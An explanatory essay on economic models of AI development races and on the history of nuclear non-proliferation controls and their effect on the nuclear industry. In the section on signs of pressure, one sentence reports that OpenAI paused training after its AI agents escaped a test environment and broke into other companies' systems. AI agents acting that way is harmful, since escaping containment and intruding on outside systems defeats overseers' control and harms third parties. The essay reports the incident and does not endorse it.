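If rents at the frontier are large but brief, each developer has a strong reason to reach the next model first. A company that spends longer on safety work gives its rivals a chance to overtake it, while a catastrophe would hurt every company, including the careful ones. Economists and philosophers have modelled this problem for more than a decade. They broadly agree that rivalry makes developers hurry, but disagree about whether more competitors always increase the risk, whether it helps for companies to know their rivals' progress, and whether companies can restrain themselves without a law.

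### Trading safety for a better chance of winning

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents an early model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

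A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team does not care who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. All choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by ε. The team stops cutting when se/μ equals 1/n, which gives

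s = μ/(en),

or complete safety if that number exceeds 1. With more teams, each is less likely to be the winner whose carelessness matters, so caution does less for it. A large μ makes everyone safer, because skill then decides the race and skipping precautions gains little.

The following table shows the probability of disaster for teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, calculated with the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

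| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the risk in every row of the table. Knowledge of teams' capabilities raises it too, although with five teams the risk is nearly the same whether they know one another's capabilities or only their own. A team that knows it is weak has reason to take more risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind will drop precautions to stay ahead.

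As an exception to the general rule, more teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 6, the risk falls from about 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five. This is because only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

### The price of another month

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) asks how much safety a developer would have to gain before it agreed to wait. The paper follows competing laboratories through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its compute between customers, safety research and capability research. The share for safety is fixed at 5%, and the lab chooses how much goes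 to capability research.

Hazard is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has happened yet. Cumulative hazard, H, is the total over the takeoff period, and the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H), so an H of 1.39 means a probability of 75%. Going slower gives safety researchers more time, and in Gan's main example a year of their work removes almost two-thirds of the hazard at every later stage. But it also prolongs exposure to the dangerous models that already exist. If safety researchers learned nothing in the extra time, delay would only add exposure, and the labs in Gan's analysis would gain nothing from slowing down, even if they all slowed down together.

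The result needs five symbols.

- N is the number of labs.
- r is the monthly discount rate, the proportion by which a month's wait reduces the value of a future payoff.
- κ measures how much a head start matters. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival to the commercial prize by exp(κ).
- π is the prize as a share of everything the labs stand to receive if no catastrophe happens. They divide the rest equally.
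- V is the value of a month, meaning the amount by which cumulative hazard would fall if every lab arrived a month later.

Suppose the labs are level and one of them considers arriving a month later on its own. It accounts for 1/N of the industry's hazard, so cumulative hazard falls by V/N and the lab's expected payoff rises by that proportion. Waiting costs it r in discounting. It also loses part of its chance of the prize, which was 1/N and falls by about κ(1/N)(1 − 1/N). Multiplying that by the size of the prize, and dividing by everything the lab can expect to receive, gives a proportional loss of κ(N − 1)π/N. The lab accepts the delay only if

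V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N.

Multiplying both sides by N gives Gan's result:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

A common rule delays all the labs together, so no lab's odds change. Each lab gets the whole of V in return for one month's discounting, so the labs gain from the delay whenever V ≥ r.

In the main example there are three labs, r is 0.25% a month, κ is 0.075 and π is one half. A month's delay costs a lab 0.25% of its expected payoff through discounting and 2.5% through worse odds. By delaying alone, it removes only a third of the hazard that a joint delay would remove, so V has to be three times the total cost of 2.75%:

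0.25% + 0.50% + 7.5% ≈ 8.3% a month.

Of the 8.25% total, 0.25% comes from ordinary discounting, 0.50% from the lab ignoring the protection its delay gives the other two labs, and 7.5% from the contest for the prize. Under a common rule, the labs need only 0.25%, about one thirty-third as much.

These percentages refer to cumulative hazard. A fall of 0.083 from 1.39 would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. At that level of danger, each racing lab would turn down an extra month, even though the risk could fall by about two percentage points if they all took it.

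### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan simulates the takeoff period under different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability research | Length in months | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Three labs, head start worth half as much (κ halved) | 8% | 29 | 49% |
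| Three labs, prize unaffected by speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

The first row is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three racing labs would put half their compute into capability research. The simulation therefore estimates how much different incentives would change the outcome if that example were right, but it gives no evidence that the danger is 75%.

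The common rule in the table is close to a halt. Labs finish only because Gan assumes that their total compute doubles every six months whatever they do. After 69 months it has grown almost 3,000-fold, so 0.06% of it is more than a lab's entire compute at the start. Investors might not fund such growth at companies that had nearly stopped improving their models. The version with a 12-month limit is easier to imagine, and it still lowers the risk by 28 percentage points.

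Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed. A racing lab then accepts a month of delay only if it cuts the hazard by at least 1.7%, about seven times the cut that labs require under a common rule. The rule lowers the risk from 25% to 3.8%. Competition for the prize explains less of the gap between racing and the common rule than it does in the 75% case. Making the prize independent of speed closes 69% of the gap, compared with 91% in the 75% case. If labs already count all the hazard they create, it closes 20%, compared with 39%. The order of the two changes matters because a lab that counts only a third of the hazard needs three times as much safety in return for any advantage it gives up, including its odds of the prize.

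Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the probability of catastrophe range from 5% to 10%. If the probability at full speed were 10%, a month's delay would cut the hazard by 0.63%; if it were 5%, the cut would be 0.31%. Both are above 0.25%, so a common rule would still slow the labs, though very little at 5%. However, the labs in this calculation count only their own lost income. Anyone who also counted the lives of people outside the industry would want to go more slowly.

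A more basic objection is that a head start may be worth less than Gan assumes. An essay in Lawfare argues that AI competition has no finish line and that rivals soon copy what a leader learns, as Goldstein and Salib also argue. If a head start is worth only half as much, the labs slow down a great deal and the risk falls to 49%. But companies act on what they expect to win, and the same essay warns that talk of a race rewards speed over caution even if nobody can win it.

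### More rivals, or one fewer

If the prize is worth three times what each lab would have without it, a racing lab will accept a month's delay only if it cuts the hazard by at least 5.0% with two labs, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. Each added lab raises this threshold because it is another rival to take the prize from and another company whose safety the rest ignore. If N is 1, the formula reduces to r, so a monopolist would behave exactly as labs do under the common rule.

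These figures depend on Gan's assumption that adding labs divides the same total hazard, at a given speed, among more companies. If each new lab instead brings its own full share of hazard, competition is strongest with three labs and then weakens, because each lab has a smaller chance of winning. Labs may then spend less on capability research as their number grows. Total risk still rises from one lab to five in Gan's simulations, because there are more sources of danger.

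A lab that slows down alone can reduce the risk only partly. Suppose one of three labs cuts its capability research to 0.06%, the level set by the common rule. The other two are still competing with each other, so they cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction the same rule would achieve if it bound all three.

### When nobody can get ahead

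Gan shows that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone ordering it. They would in effect work on one shared frontier, so a lab that did more research would speed up its rivals' arrival as much as its own and could not improve its odds of winning the prize. The extra research would also raise the hazard of the shared frontier and the speed of the lab's own arrival in the same proportion. The lab would therefore weigh hazard against speed as the whole industry does, and stop where V equals r.

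Complete publication reduces capability research more here than abolishing the prize for speed would. Labs with separate frontiers and no such prize still put 0.33% of their compute into capability research, because each ignores the danger it creates for the others. Under complete publication, the average is 0.06%.

Gan gives three reasons why real publication would fall short of this. A lab that publishes late keeps a head start until it does, so part of the contest returns. A lab that keeps some research private again has something to gain from speed. Foreign rivals can also read the findings, which Gan's model leaves out. This may be the most serious problem for a government that fears another country more than its own companies. The result also concerns publishing research findings rather than a model's weights, and it does not cover what people might do with a copy of a dangerous model.

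Even if publication works perfectly, the safety it brings comes with less funding for innovation. Labs slow down because they can no longer profit from being first, and Goldstein and Salib expect that same profit to pay for innovation.

Audits do not remove that profit. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 provides for safety controls and outside auditors but sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model the labs race as before. Audits could still lower the risk by getting companies to do more safety work. If every lab spent 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. Because conditions would be safer, the labs would put all their remaining compute into capability research. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the risk would be about 4%.

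More productive safety research has a similar effect. If it yielded 25% more knowledge and the labs kept to the same speed, the risk would fall to 63%. In the model the labs speed up, so it falls only to 66%. This suggests that companies would give up part of the added safety to go faster, but it gives no reason to think that audits are useless.

### Restraint without a law

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one research share for the whole takeoff period and cannot react to the others. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to a maximum of 1. A safety threshold, which stands for what researchers and institutions can handle, rises at a steady speed g between 0 and 1. A catastrophe can happen only when the more advanced firm is above the threshold, and it ends both firms' profits.

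A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability advances and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does, with α larger than β. If both firms race instead of keeping to the threshold, each gains (1 − g)(α − β) in profit growth. If the hazard is lower than this gain, they race, and no promise to stay at the threshold is credible. A firm that slows down while its rival races loses (1 − g)α in profit growth. If the hazard is higher than this loss, a firm would rather slow down for a while even alone, so permanent racing cannot be an equilibrium. If the hazard is between the two values, either racing or staying at the threshold can last.

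Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle case with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which put the limits at 0.5 and 1.0, and an effective hazard of 0.9, which lies between them. If a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, its payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races too. Both firms would do better if both slowed down, and in this range each races only because it expects the other to.

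People often compare the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* made the comparison when employees of the leading laboratories petitioned for a slowdown in July 2026. The essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that AI developers do not face those payoffs. Gan's labs face something like them, since each would gain by breaking a pledge to keep to the common pace. Fudenberg and Koh's firms do not face them in the middle case, where a firm that trusts its rival to slow down wants to slow down as well, so trust could partly replace a law.

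Pacing is easier to sustain when firms can see each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh consider a delay L between building a model internally and deploying it, during which rivals cannot observe it. A firm that secretly races for that long gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rivals can respond. If the paced rate g is half of full speed and the delay is six months, the lead equals three months of development at full speed. At intermediate levels of hazard, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough. An outside evaluator working inside the company, such as the research organisation METR, could shorten the delay by reporting on models before their release.

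Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of rivals makes a race more dangerous, but they assume that teams choose once and cannot respond afterwards, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt a team to cut precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when a rival speeds up, firms can punish it by racing too, but only if they know what it is doing. Their assumption that firms can respond seems closer to the truth, since real companies train one AI model after another. The assumption of a single choice may fit a company that expects the next AI model to decide everything.

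In Fudenberg and Koh's model, even firms that trust each other keep racing if capability is already far above the safety threshold, because waiting for safety to catch up would cost them too much income and leave them exposed for too long anyway. Their decisions also depend on what they believe, so a real danger will not restrain them if their executives regard it as negligible.

### Fewer and richer developers

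In Gan's model, each new lab has its own compute. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead divides a fixed pool of resources among the competing firms, each of which splits its share between speed and safety. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means a system that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. In this model, as the number of firms grows, a larger share of the pool goes to speed, and AGI becomes more likely to end in disaster.

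When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A firm that left the race would still suffer if a rival caused a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. UChicago Harris (2026), describing work by two of its economists and their co-author, uses this to explain why executives warn about AI while investing billions in it. On this explanation, they may sincerely want rules that bind everyone. The account also suggests that a firm that could credibly commit to caution would lead its competitors to slow down. Gan is less optimistic. In Gan's model, how rivals respond to a small act of restraint depends on the size of the prize, and in the main example they do not respond.

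*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) had earlier reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors. In its model, players compete for a prize through an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it passes some unknown limit. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, and further players make everyone less reckless. Together with the exceptions in Armstrong's and Gan's models, this suggests that going from one developer to two raises the risk more reliably than going from four to five. Reducing five frontier developers to three might therefore sacrifice competition for little gain in safety.

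Experiments provide little evidence about this risk. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), language models played simplified AI races. In games with three to five players, the results varied by model and showed no consistent relation to the number of players. The models sometimes lost track of the state of the game even when they could recall its rules, so their choices are weak evidence about how companies would behave.

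A monopoly can also speed up AI development. Vipra and Korinek point out that a few large firms earning monopoly rents have more money for development than many firms with small profits, and could use their power as buyers to get more for it. Gan's model leaves this out by assuming that compute grows at the same rate whoever owns it. Under Gan's assumptions about research, a company with three times the compute would advance about 1.7 times as fast if it spent the same share on capability research.

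A monopolist with no rivals has no race to win, and in Gan's formula it would choose to go slowly however rich it was. The effect that Vipra and Korinek describe therefore requires some other reason to hurry, such as a foreign competitor or the threat of a new entrant. This complicates the idea of a contestable monopoly, because the threat of entry that keeps its prices down also gives it a reason to hurry.

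Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but that it lowers the risk of disaster when there are fewer firms than the critical number and raises it when there are more. With few competitors, a richer firm can spend more on safety as well as speed. For this reason, Dziuda suggests limiting the number of developers and then supporting those that remain, which would also make them harder to challenge.

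### Signs of pressure, and of restraint

The clearest reported case of competition shortening safety work is at OpenAI. Testers had six months to examine GPT-4 but only days to examine o3, according to an April 2025 Financial Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. People involved said that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that the account came from eight people familiar with the matter, who also described fewer resources and less thorough tests.

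These testers did not think their shorter test was as good as a long one, although better tools can make up for less time. A short test might miss worrying abilities, some of which were found in GPT-4 only after two months of testing, as TechBriefly (2025) relays. Still, the evidence for the motive is the opinion of the newspaper's unnamed insiders, and one company's change of practice cannot show how much of it competition caused. A company in a hurry to earn revenue might cut testing even without a close rival.

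More people have since described the pressure openly. More than 1,200 people from leading AI companies signed the petition of July 2026, which cited "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no laboratory could slow down alone. In September OpenAI reported that its AI agents were producing more than three days of research output for each day of human work. In the same few days its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues would expect this of a company that dislikes the race but sees no advantage in leaving it. A company that wants credit for caution without slowing down might also behave this way.

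Companies have nevertheless slowed down without waiting for their rivals. Altman said that OpenAI paused model training after its agents escaped a test environment and broke into other companies' systems. Anthropic said that no incident had prompted its own delay of at least six weeks.

Labs can make such pauses and still race, because a short pause only slightly lowers their chance of winning. On Gan's figures, arriving six weeks later than two level rivals would lower a lab's chance of the prize from 33% to about 31%. A company might well accept that for the sake of better security or its reputation with customers and governments. A year's delay would lower its chance to about 17%, and no frontier developer has yet accepted anything like that on its own.

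Withholding a finished model is limited evidence of restraint, since the company can still use the model for its own research. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview probably reduced misuse, but it did not by itself slow the development of the next model. If companies release their best models later, or only to selected customers, their rivals also know less about their progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's theoretical model, this makes an agreement on the pace of development harder to keep, unless an evaluator inside the company can report its progress to the others.

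## How nuclear proliferation was controlled and what that did to the nuclear industry

Rivals can hold one another to a common pace only if each can tell what the others are doing. This was easier for governments trying to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, because a weapon requires several kilograms of fissile material, which is very hard to produce. Since the 1940s they have tried to control who produces it through state monopolies, licences for private companies and agreements among exporters. These methods had very different effects on competition.

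### Enriched uranium and plutonium

A nuclear explosion needs a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others. Uranium is the only natural material that can sustain one. But only its lighter form, uranium-235, splits readily, and it makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. Almost all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235. The two forms are chemically almost identical, so a plant separates them by their tiny difference in weight, repeating the same step many times. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units, and enrichment companies sell their services in the same units.

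Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3–5% uranium-235, while a bomb typically uses about 90%. Most of the work of reaching 90% goes into the first few percentage points, because that is when there is the most uranium-238 to remove. A plant that leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in its waste needs about 193 units of enrichment work to make one kilogram of 90% uranium.

| Uranium-235 content | Uranium-238 atoms for each uranium-235 atom | Share of the 193 units already done |
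|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 140 | 0% |
| 4% (power reactor) | 24 | 74% |
| 20% (some research reactors) | 4 | 92% |
| 90% (weapon) | 0.1 | 100% |

An enrichment plant that is small by commercial standards can make enough weapons-grade uranium for many bombs a year. Fuelling one large power reactor takes roughly 100,000 units of enrichment work a year. The same capacity could instead produce about 500 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, enough for some 18 bombs at 25 kilograms of uranium-235 each, the quantity international inspectors use as a yardstick.

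Plutonium can also sustain a chain reaction. It forms inside a reactor when some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. Reprocessing plants dissolve the used fuel in acid and extract the plutonium for new fuel or bombs. Ordinary chemistry is enough to separate them because plutonium and uranium are different elements, but the used fuel is so radioactive that operators must work by remote control behind thick shielding.

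Both kinds of plant used to be hard to hide as well as expensive. The American enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were huge and used enormous amounts of electricity. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, the first detailed American plan for international control, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) thought this would probably always be so but warned that it was "not a law of nature". Gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed, later did the same work with about a fiftieth of the electricity needed for gaseous diffusion, Oak Ridge's main method. A country can put them in an ordinary-looking building or underground.

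### The plan for an international monopoly

The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report, named after the chairs of the two groups behind it, unanimously rejected the obvious plan, in which countries would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check. Civil and military nuclear work share many of the same steps, so inspectors would have to judge what the operators intended. A single diffusion plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to watch scientists as well as instruments. The report also doubted that capable people would want such a job, or that an agency that did nothing but policing could keep up with the technology.

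The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an international authority that would run every dangerous activity: uranium mining, enrichment, plutonium production and research on atomic explosives. Nobody would have to guess why a country had opened a uranium mine, because opening one would be a violation. Countries and companies could carry out safer activities under licence, including medical research and some power generation. The report estimated that about half of atomic power could be open to competition, while the authority would generate the other half as it made the fuel.

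The line between safe and dangerous depended partly on "denaturing", which meant adding a hard-to-remove substance to reactor fuel to make it unsuitable for bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a speculative technical fix that history has not borne out. The competitive half of the industry would therefore have been less safe than the board believed.

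Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to represent the United States, presented a changed version to the United Nations in June 1946. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded punishments that no great power could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the controls were working. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Baruch also moved responsibility for mining and refining towards private industry, possibly to preserve companies' autonomy. The speech, however, left for later the decision on how to control each type of deposit.

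Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, starting with a ban on atomic weapons and the destruction of all existing ones within three months, with no change to the veto. Each proposal would have left the other side exposed. Baruch wanted an early survey of Soviet uranium, so the United States could have learned what it wanted to know and then abandoned the plan and kept its bombs. Gromyko wanted the United States to disarm before anyone could be sure that the Soviet Union was not secretly building a bomb.

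The UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed Baruch's proposals in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The proposals went no further because the Soviet Union could veto them in the Security Council, as the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains.

Better drafting would probably not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have seemed to Moscow to threaten its survival, because they could have revealed targets to an attacker. In August 1945 Stalin had also launched a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Many American officials valued their nuclear monopoly and expected it to last for years, but the Soviet Union ended it with a successful test in August 1949.

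### From state monopoly to licensed companies

In 1946 the United States also created a government monopoly at home through the Atomic Energy Act. The government owned all material usable in a chain reaction, and a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), took over the wartime bomb programme. Private companies could work for the AEC as contractors but could not own the material. TIME's *THE ATOM* complained that the law "blocks the gateway to commercial atomic power", and reported that the AEC wanted Congress to loosen it.

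In 1954 Congress allowed companies to own reactors and use nuclear material if they had a licence, and gave them better access to patents and technical information. The government kept legal title to the material until 1964. Congress mainly wanted an industry that was "economically independent and internally competitive", in the words of *Atomic Energy Act 68 Stat 919 (1954)*. Secrecy was also protecting less by then, because the Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953. *Atomic Energy Acts* adds that Republicans on the responsible committee had always favoured private ownership.

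Congress left enrichment in government hands, in plants that the Atomic Energy Commission had built for weapons, and the government did not sell the business until 1998. By the 1970s dozens of American electricity companies owned or had ordered reactors, while one public agency supplied the enrichment. None of those companies could make bomb material, because they had no enrichment plants and no way to extract the plutonium in their used fuel. The government could therefore let many companies own reactors while strictly controlling one step in producing the fuel.

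### Inspectors, a treaty and lists of exports

The UN dissolved its Atomic Energy Commission in 1952. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments founded in 1957, was much weaker than the authority Baruch had proposed, as the forum essay *you need to know about the baruch plan* points out. The agency does not own uranium mines or run enrichment plants. Its inspectors check records, measure material and install seals and cameras to confirm that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Governments had adopted something close to the inspection system that the 1946 board had rejected, though at first it covered only a limited number of facilities.

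The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, extended inspection to most of the world. Countries that had not tested a nuclear device before 1967 agreed never to acquire one and to accept IAEA inspections. The five that had (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons if they joined, but could not help others to get them. In return for inspections, the treaty preserved every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy and committed them all to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Governments still disagree about whether that right includes enrichment. A country that enriches uranium under inspection can obey the treaty while shortening the time it would need to build a bomb.

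The treaty also forbids exports of nuclear material and specialised equipment to countries without nuclear weapons unless inspectors can follow the material. It doesn't list what counts as specialised equipment, so in 1971 a group of exporting countries began to draw up a list. The group, called the Zangger Committee after its Swiss chairman, published its "trigger list" in 1974, so named because exporting anything on it triggers a requirement for inspections.

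In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. It had made the plutonium in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and neither had France, which was becoming a major exporter. If treaty members tightened their export terms, buyers could turn to France. The United States therefore brought together seven suppliers, including France and the Soviet Union, in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group agreed on common export conditions and published them in 1978.

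Competition for reactor orders had been weakening those conditions. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil enrichment and reprocessing technology along with power reactors, a package that American manufacturers could not match because their government would not let them export such technology. France had agreed to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan, but American pressure ended both deals. The Suppliers Group resembles a cartel in that competitors agree on terms of sale, but the terms cover inspections and sensitive technology, and members can still compete on price.

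After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme while it was a member of the treaty. The programme relied heavily on equipment that also had ordinary industrial uses. The Suppliers Group, which had not met since 1978, added such equipment to its controls in 1992, and the IAEA later gained wider powers to look for undeclared sites. The Group now has 48 member governments.

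### Antitrust review as part of a reactor licence

Private ownership of reactors, unlike a state monopoly, created the risk that a large electricity company would use a nuclear plant built on taxpayer-financed technology to dominate its region. Section 105 of the 1954 Act kept nuclear companies subject to antitrust law and required the licensing body to consider competition as well as safety.

The licensing body asked the Attorney General for advice on an application and could hold a hearing. It then had to decide whether the licensed activities would "create or maintain a situation inconsistent with the antitrust laws", according to OpenJurist's *42 USC 2135*. If so, it could refuse the licence or attach conditions, but it also had to weigh other factors, such as the need for power in the area.

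For years the antitrust review had little effect. The AEC licensed commercial-scale reactors as research projects, which exempted them from the review, and a federal court accepted the practice in 1969 when Statesville and other North Carolina cities challenged it. Congress ended this exemption in 1970. The amendment history in Counsel Stack's *Antitrust provisions governing licenses* shows that Congress also extended the Attorney General's time to advise from 90 days to 180.

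Small municipal and cooperative utilities then used the reviews to bargain with large neighbouring utilities. They could rarely afford a reactor, and many depended on a neighbour's transmission lines to buy electricity from anyone else. Regulators required Alabama Power to offer a cooperative a share in its Farley plant and to transmit electricity for the cooperative. A federal appeals court upheld those conditions in 1982. Utilities in Ohio later asked for similar conditions to be lifted because nuclear power had turned out to cost more than the alternatives. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over licensing in 1975, refused, and another appeals court upheld the refusal in 1995.

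By then the reviews were in decline. In 1993 a court ruled that renewing a licence did not require an antitrust review. The decision, which ELR's *American Pub. Power Ass'n v. NRC* (1993) summarises, depended partly on a congressional report in which "review" was probably a misprint for "renew". In 2005 Congress ended antitrust reviews of all future reactor applications, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Price-Anderson Act Financial Protection Regulations and Elimination of Antitrust Reviews* (2005) records. The reviews served little purpose by then, because federal energy regulators had gained the power to make utilities open their transmission lines and no company had ordered a new American reactor since 1978.

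Section 105 gave some small utilities access they would probably not have won otherwise. But it dealt with competition among sellers of electricity and did nothing about the industry's most concentrated market, in which the AEC was the seller.

### One seller of enrichment

Through the 1960s the AEC was the only commercial supplier of enrichment to countries outside the communist bloc. It set prices to recover the government's costs rather than to maximise profit, and in the late 1960s it charged about $26 per unit of enrichment. Foreign customers had to accept limits on what they did with the uranium, so the monopoly gave the US government influence over their nuclear programmes.

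Customers suffered more from shortage and uncertainty than from high prices. In 1973 the AEC began requiring them to sign long-term contracts years before the first delivery. In 1974 it stopped accepting orders because its capacity was fully booked. Utilities that had planned reactors around American fuel could no longer count on getting it.

Some European governments had already decided not to depend on one supplier. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to develop centrifuges together, and their company, Urenco, became a lasting competitor. France led another group, Eurodif, which built a large diffusion plant. The Soviet Union also began selling enrichment to Western utilities. The American price passed $100 in the early 1980s, partly because of inflation and expensive electricity, and by the middle of the decade the United States had lost about half of a market it had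 once monopolised. Only governments willing to spend heavily for reasons other than profit had been able to challenge the monopoly.

Their entry gave buyers a choice, but it also helped nuclear weapons spread. In the mid-1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer working for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan. His network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Poor security explains the theft better than competition does, since designs could also have been stolen from a monopolist's plant. But Europeans had developed this compact technology largely to avoid depending on the United States, and would have had less reason to if American supply had been more reliable.

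Protecting American uranium mines had a similar unintended effect. From the mid-1960s the AEC refused to enrich foreign uranium for use in American reactors. Foreign producers, shut out of the biggest market, formed a cartel in 1972. Uranium prices rose several-fold over the next four years, and American buyers and producers spent years in court over the cause. The oil crisis and the AEC's long contracts had also increased demand, so it is uncertain how much of the rise the cartel caused.

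Non-proliferation policy almost entirely ended commercial reprocessing in the United States. President Carter halted it in 1977, hoping other countries would follow, but France and Britain continued. A nearly finished private plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, never began reprocessing. President Reagan lifted the ban in 1981, but no company returned, which suggests that cheap uranium had made the business unattractive anyway.

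Four suppliers, from Russia, western Europe and China, still provide nearly all uranium enrichment, and Russia's Rosatom has more than 40% of world capacity. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western utilities looked for other suppliers, and in 2024 the United States banned Russian enriched uranium, with temporary exceptions. The price of enrichment roughly tripled between early 2022 and 2025. New companies cannot respond quickly to such an increase because plants take years to build and governments restrict the technology.

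### How much the controls achieved

When governments were negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty, some forecasters expected 25 to 30 nuclear-armed states within twenty years. Ten countries have built nuclear weapons, counting Israel, which has never confirmed that it has them. Six had built them when the treaty came into force in 1970, and India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have done so in the 56 years since. South Africa later dismantled its six bombs, leaving nine nuclear-armed states. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also gave up weapons they had inherited from the Soviet Union.

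The treaty did not cause all of this restraint. Many of its members never wanted a bomb, and others relied on the protection of a nuclear-armed ally. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found that membership made countries less likely to seek nuclear weapons, even after accounting for less interested countries being more likely to join. Nicholas Miller, another political scientist, emphasises the threat of American sanctions. In his account, the threat deterred countries that depended on the United States, so most of those that sought weapons anyway had little to lose from sanctions.

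South Korea's experience shows why these causes are hard to separate. In the mid-1970s its government had a secret weapons programme and was buying the French reprocessing plant. The United States threatened to withhold finance for a power reactor and to reconsider the military alliance, and South Korea cancelled the purchase. American pressure worked because South Korea relied on the United States for its defence and its civil nuclear industry. A country with several competing suppliers and no need for an ally would have been much harder to persuade.

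Proliferation controls failed to stop four countries. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea joined, broke its inspection agreement, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Controls on material and equipment can slow a determined government for years and give others time to respond, but they do not remove its reasons for wanting a weapon.

### The charge of unfairness

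Critics, above all in India, have long objected that the treaty based a permanent privilege on a date. The five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 could keep them, and everyone else had to give up the option. France and China had this status for more than twenty years before they joined in 1992. When the original 25-year term ended in 1995, the members extended the treaty indefinitely, so countries without weapons lost the chance to make a later renewal depend on disarmament.

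In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that the parties must conclude disarmament negotiations as well as hold them, but it set no deadline. The number of warheads worldwide has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, yet none of the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states has given up its arsenal. Defenders of the treaty reply that countries without weapons also benefit, since their neighbours are under the same restraint. That is a good reason to stay in the treaty, but it does not address the complaint that the five have kept their weapons.

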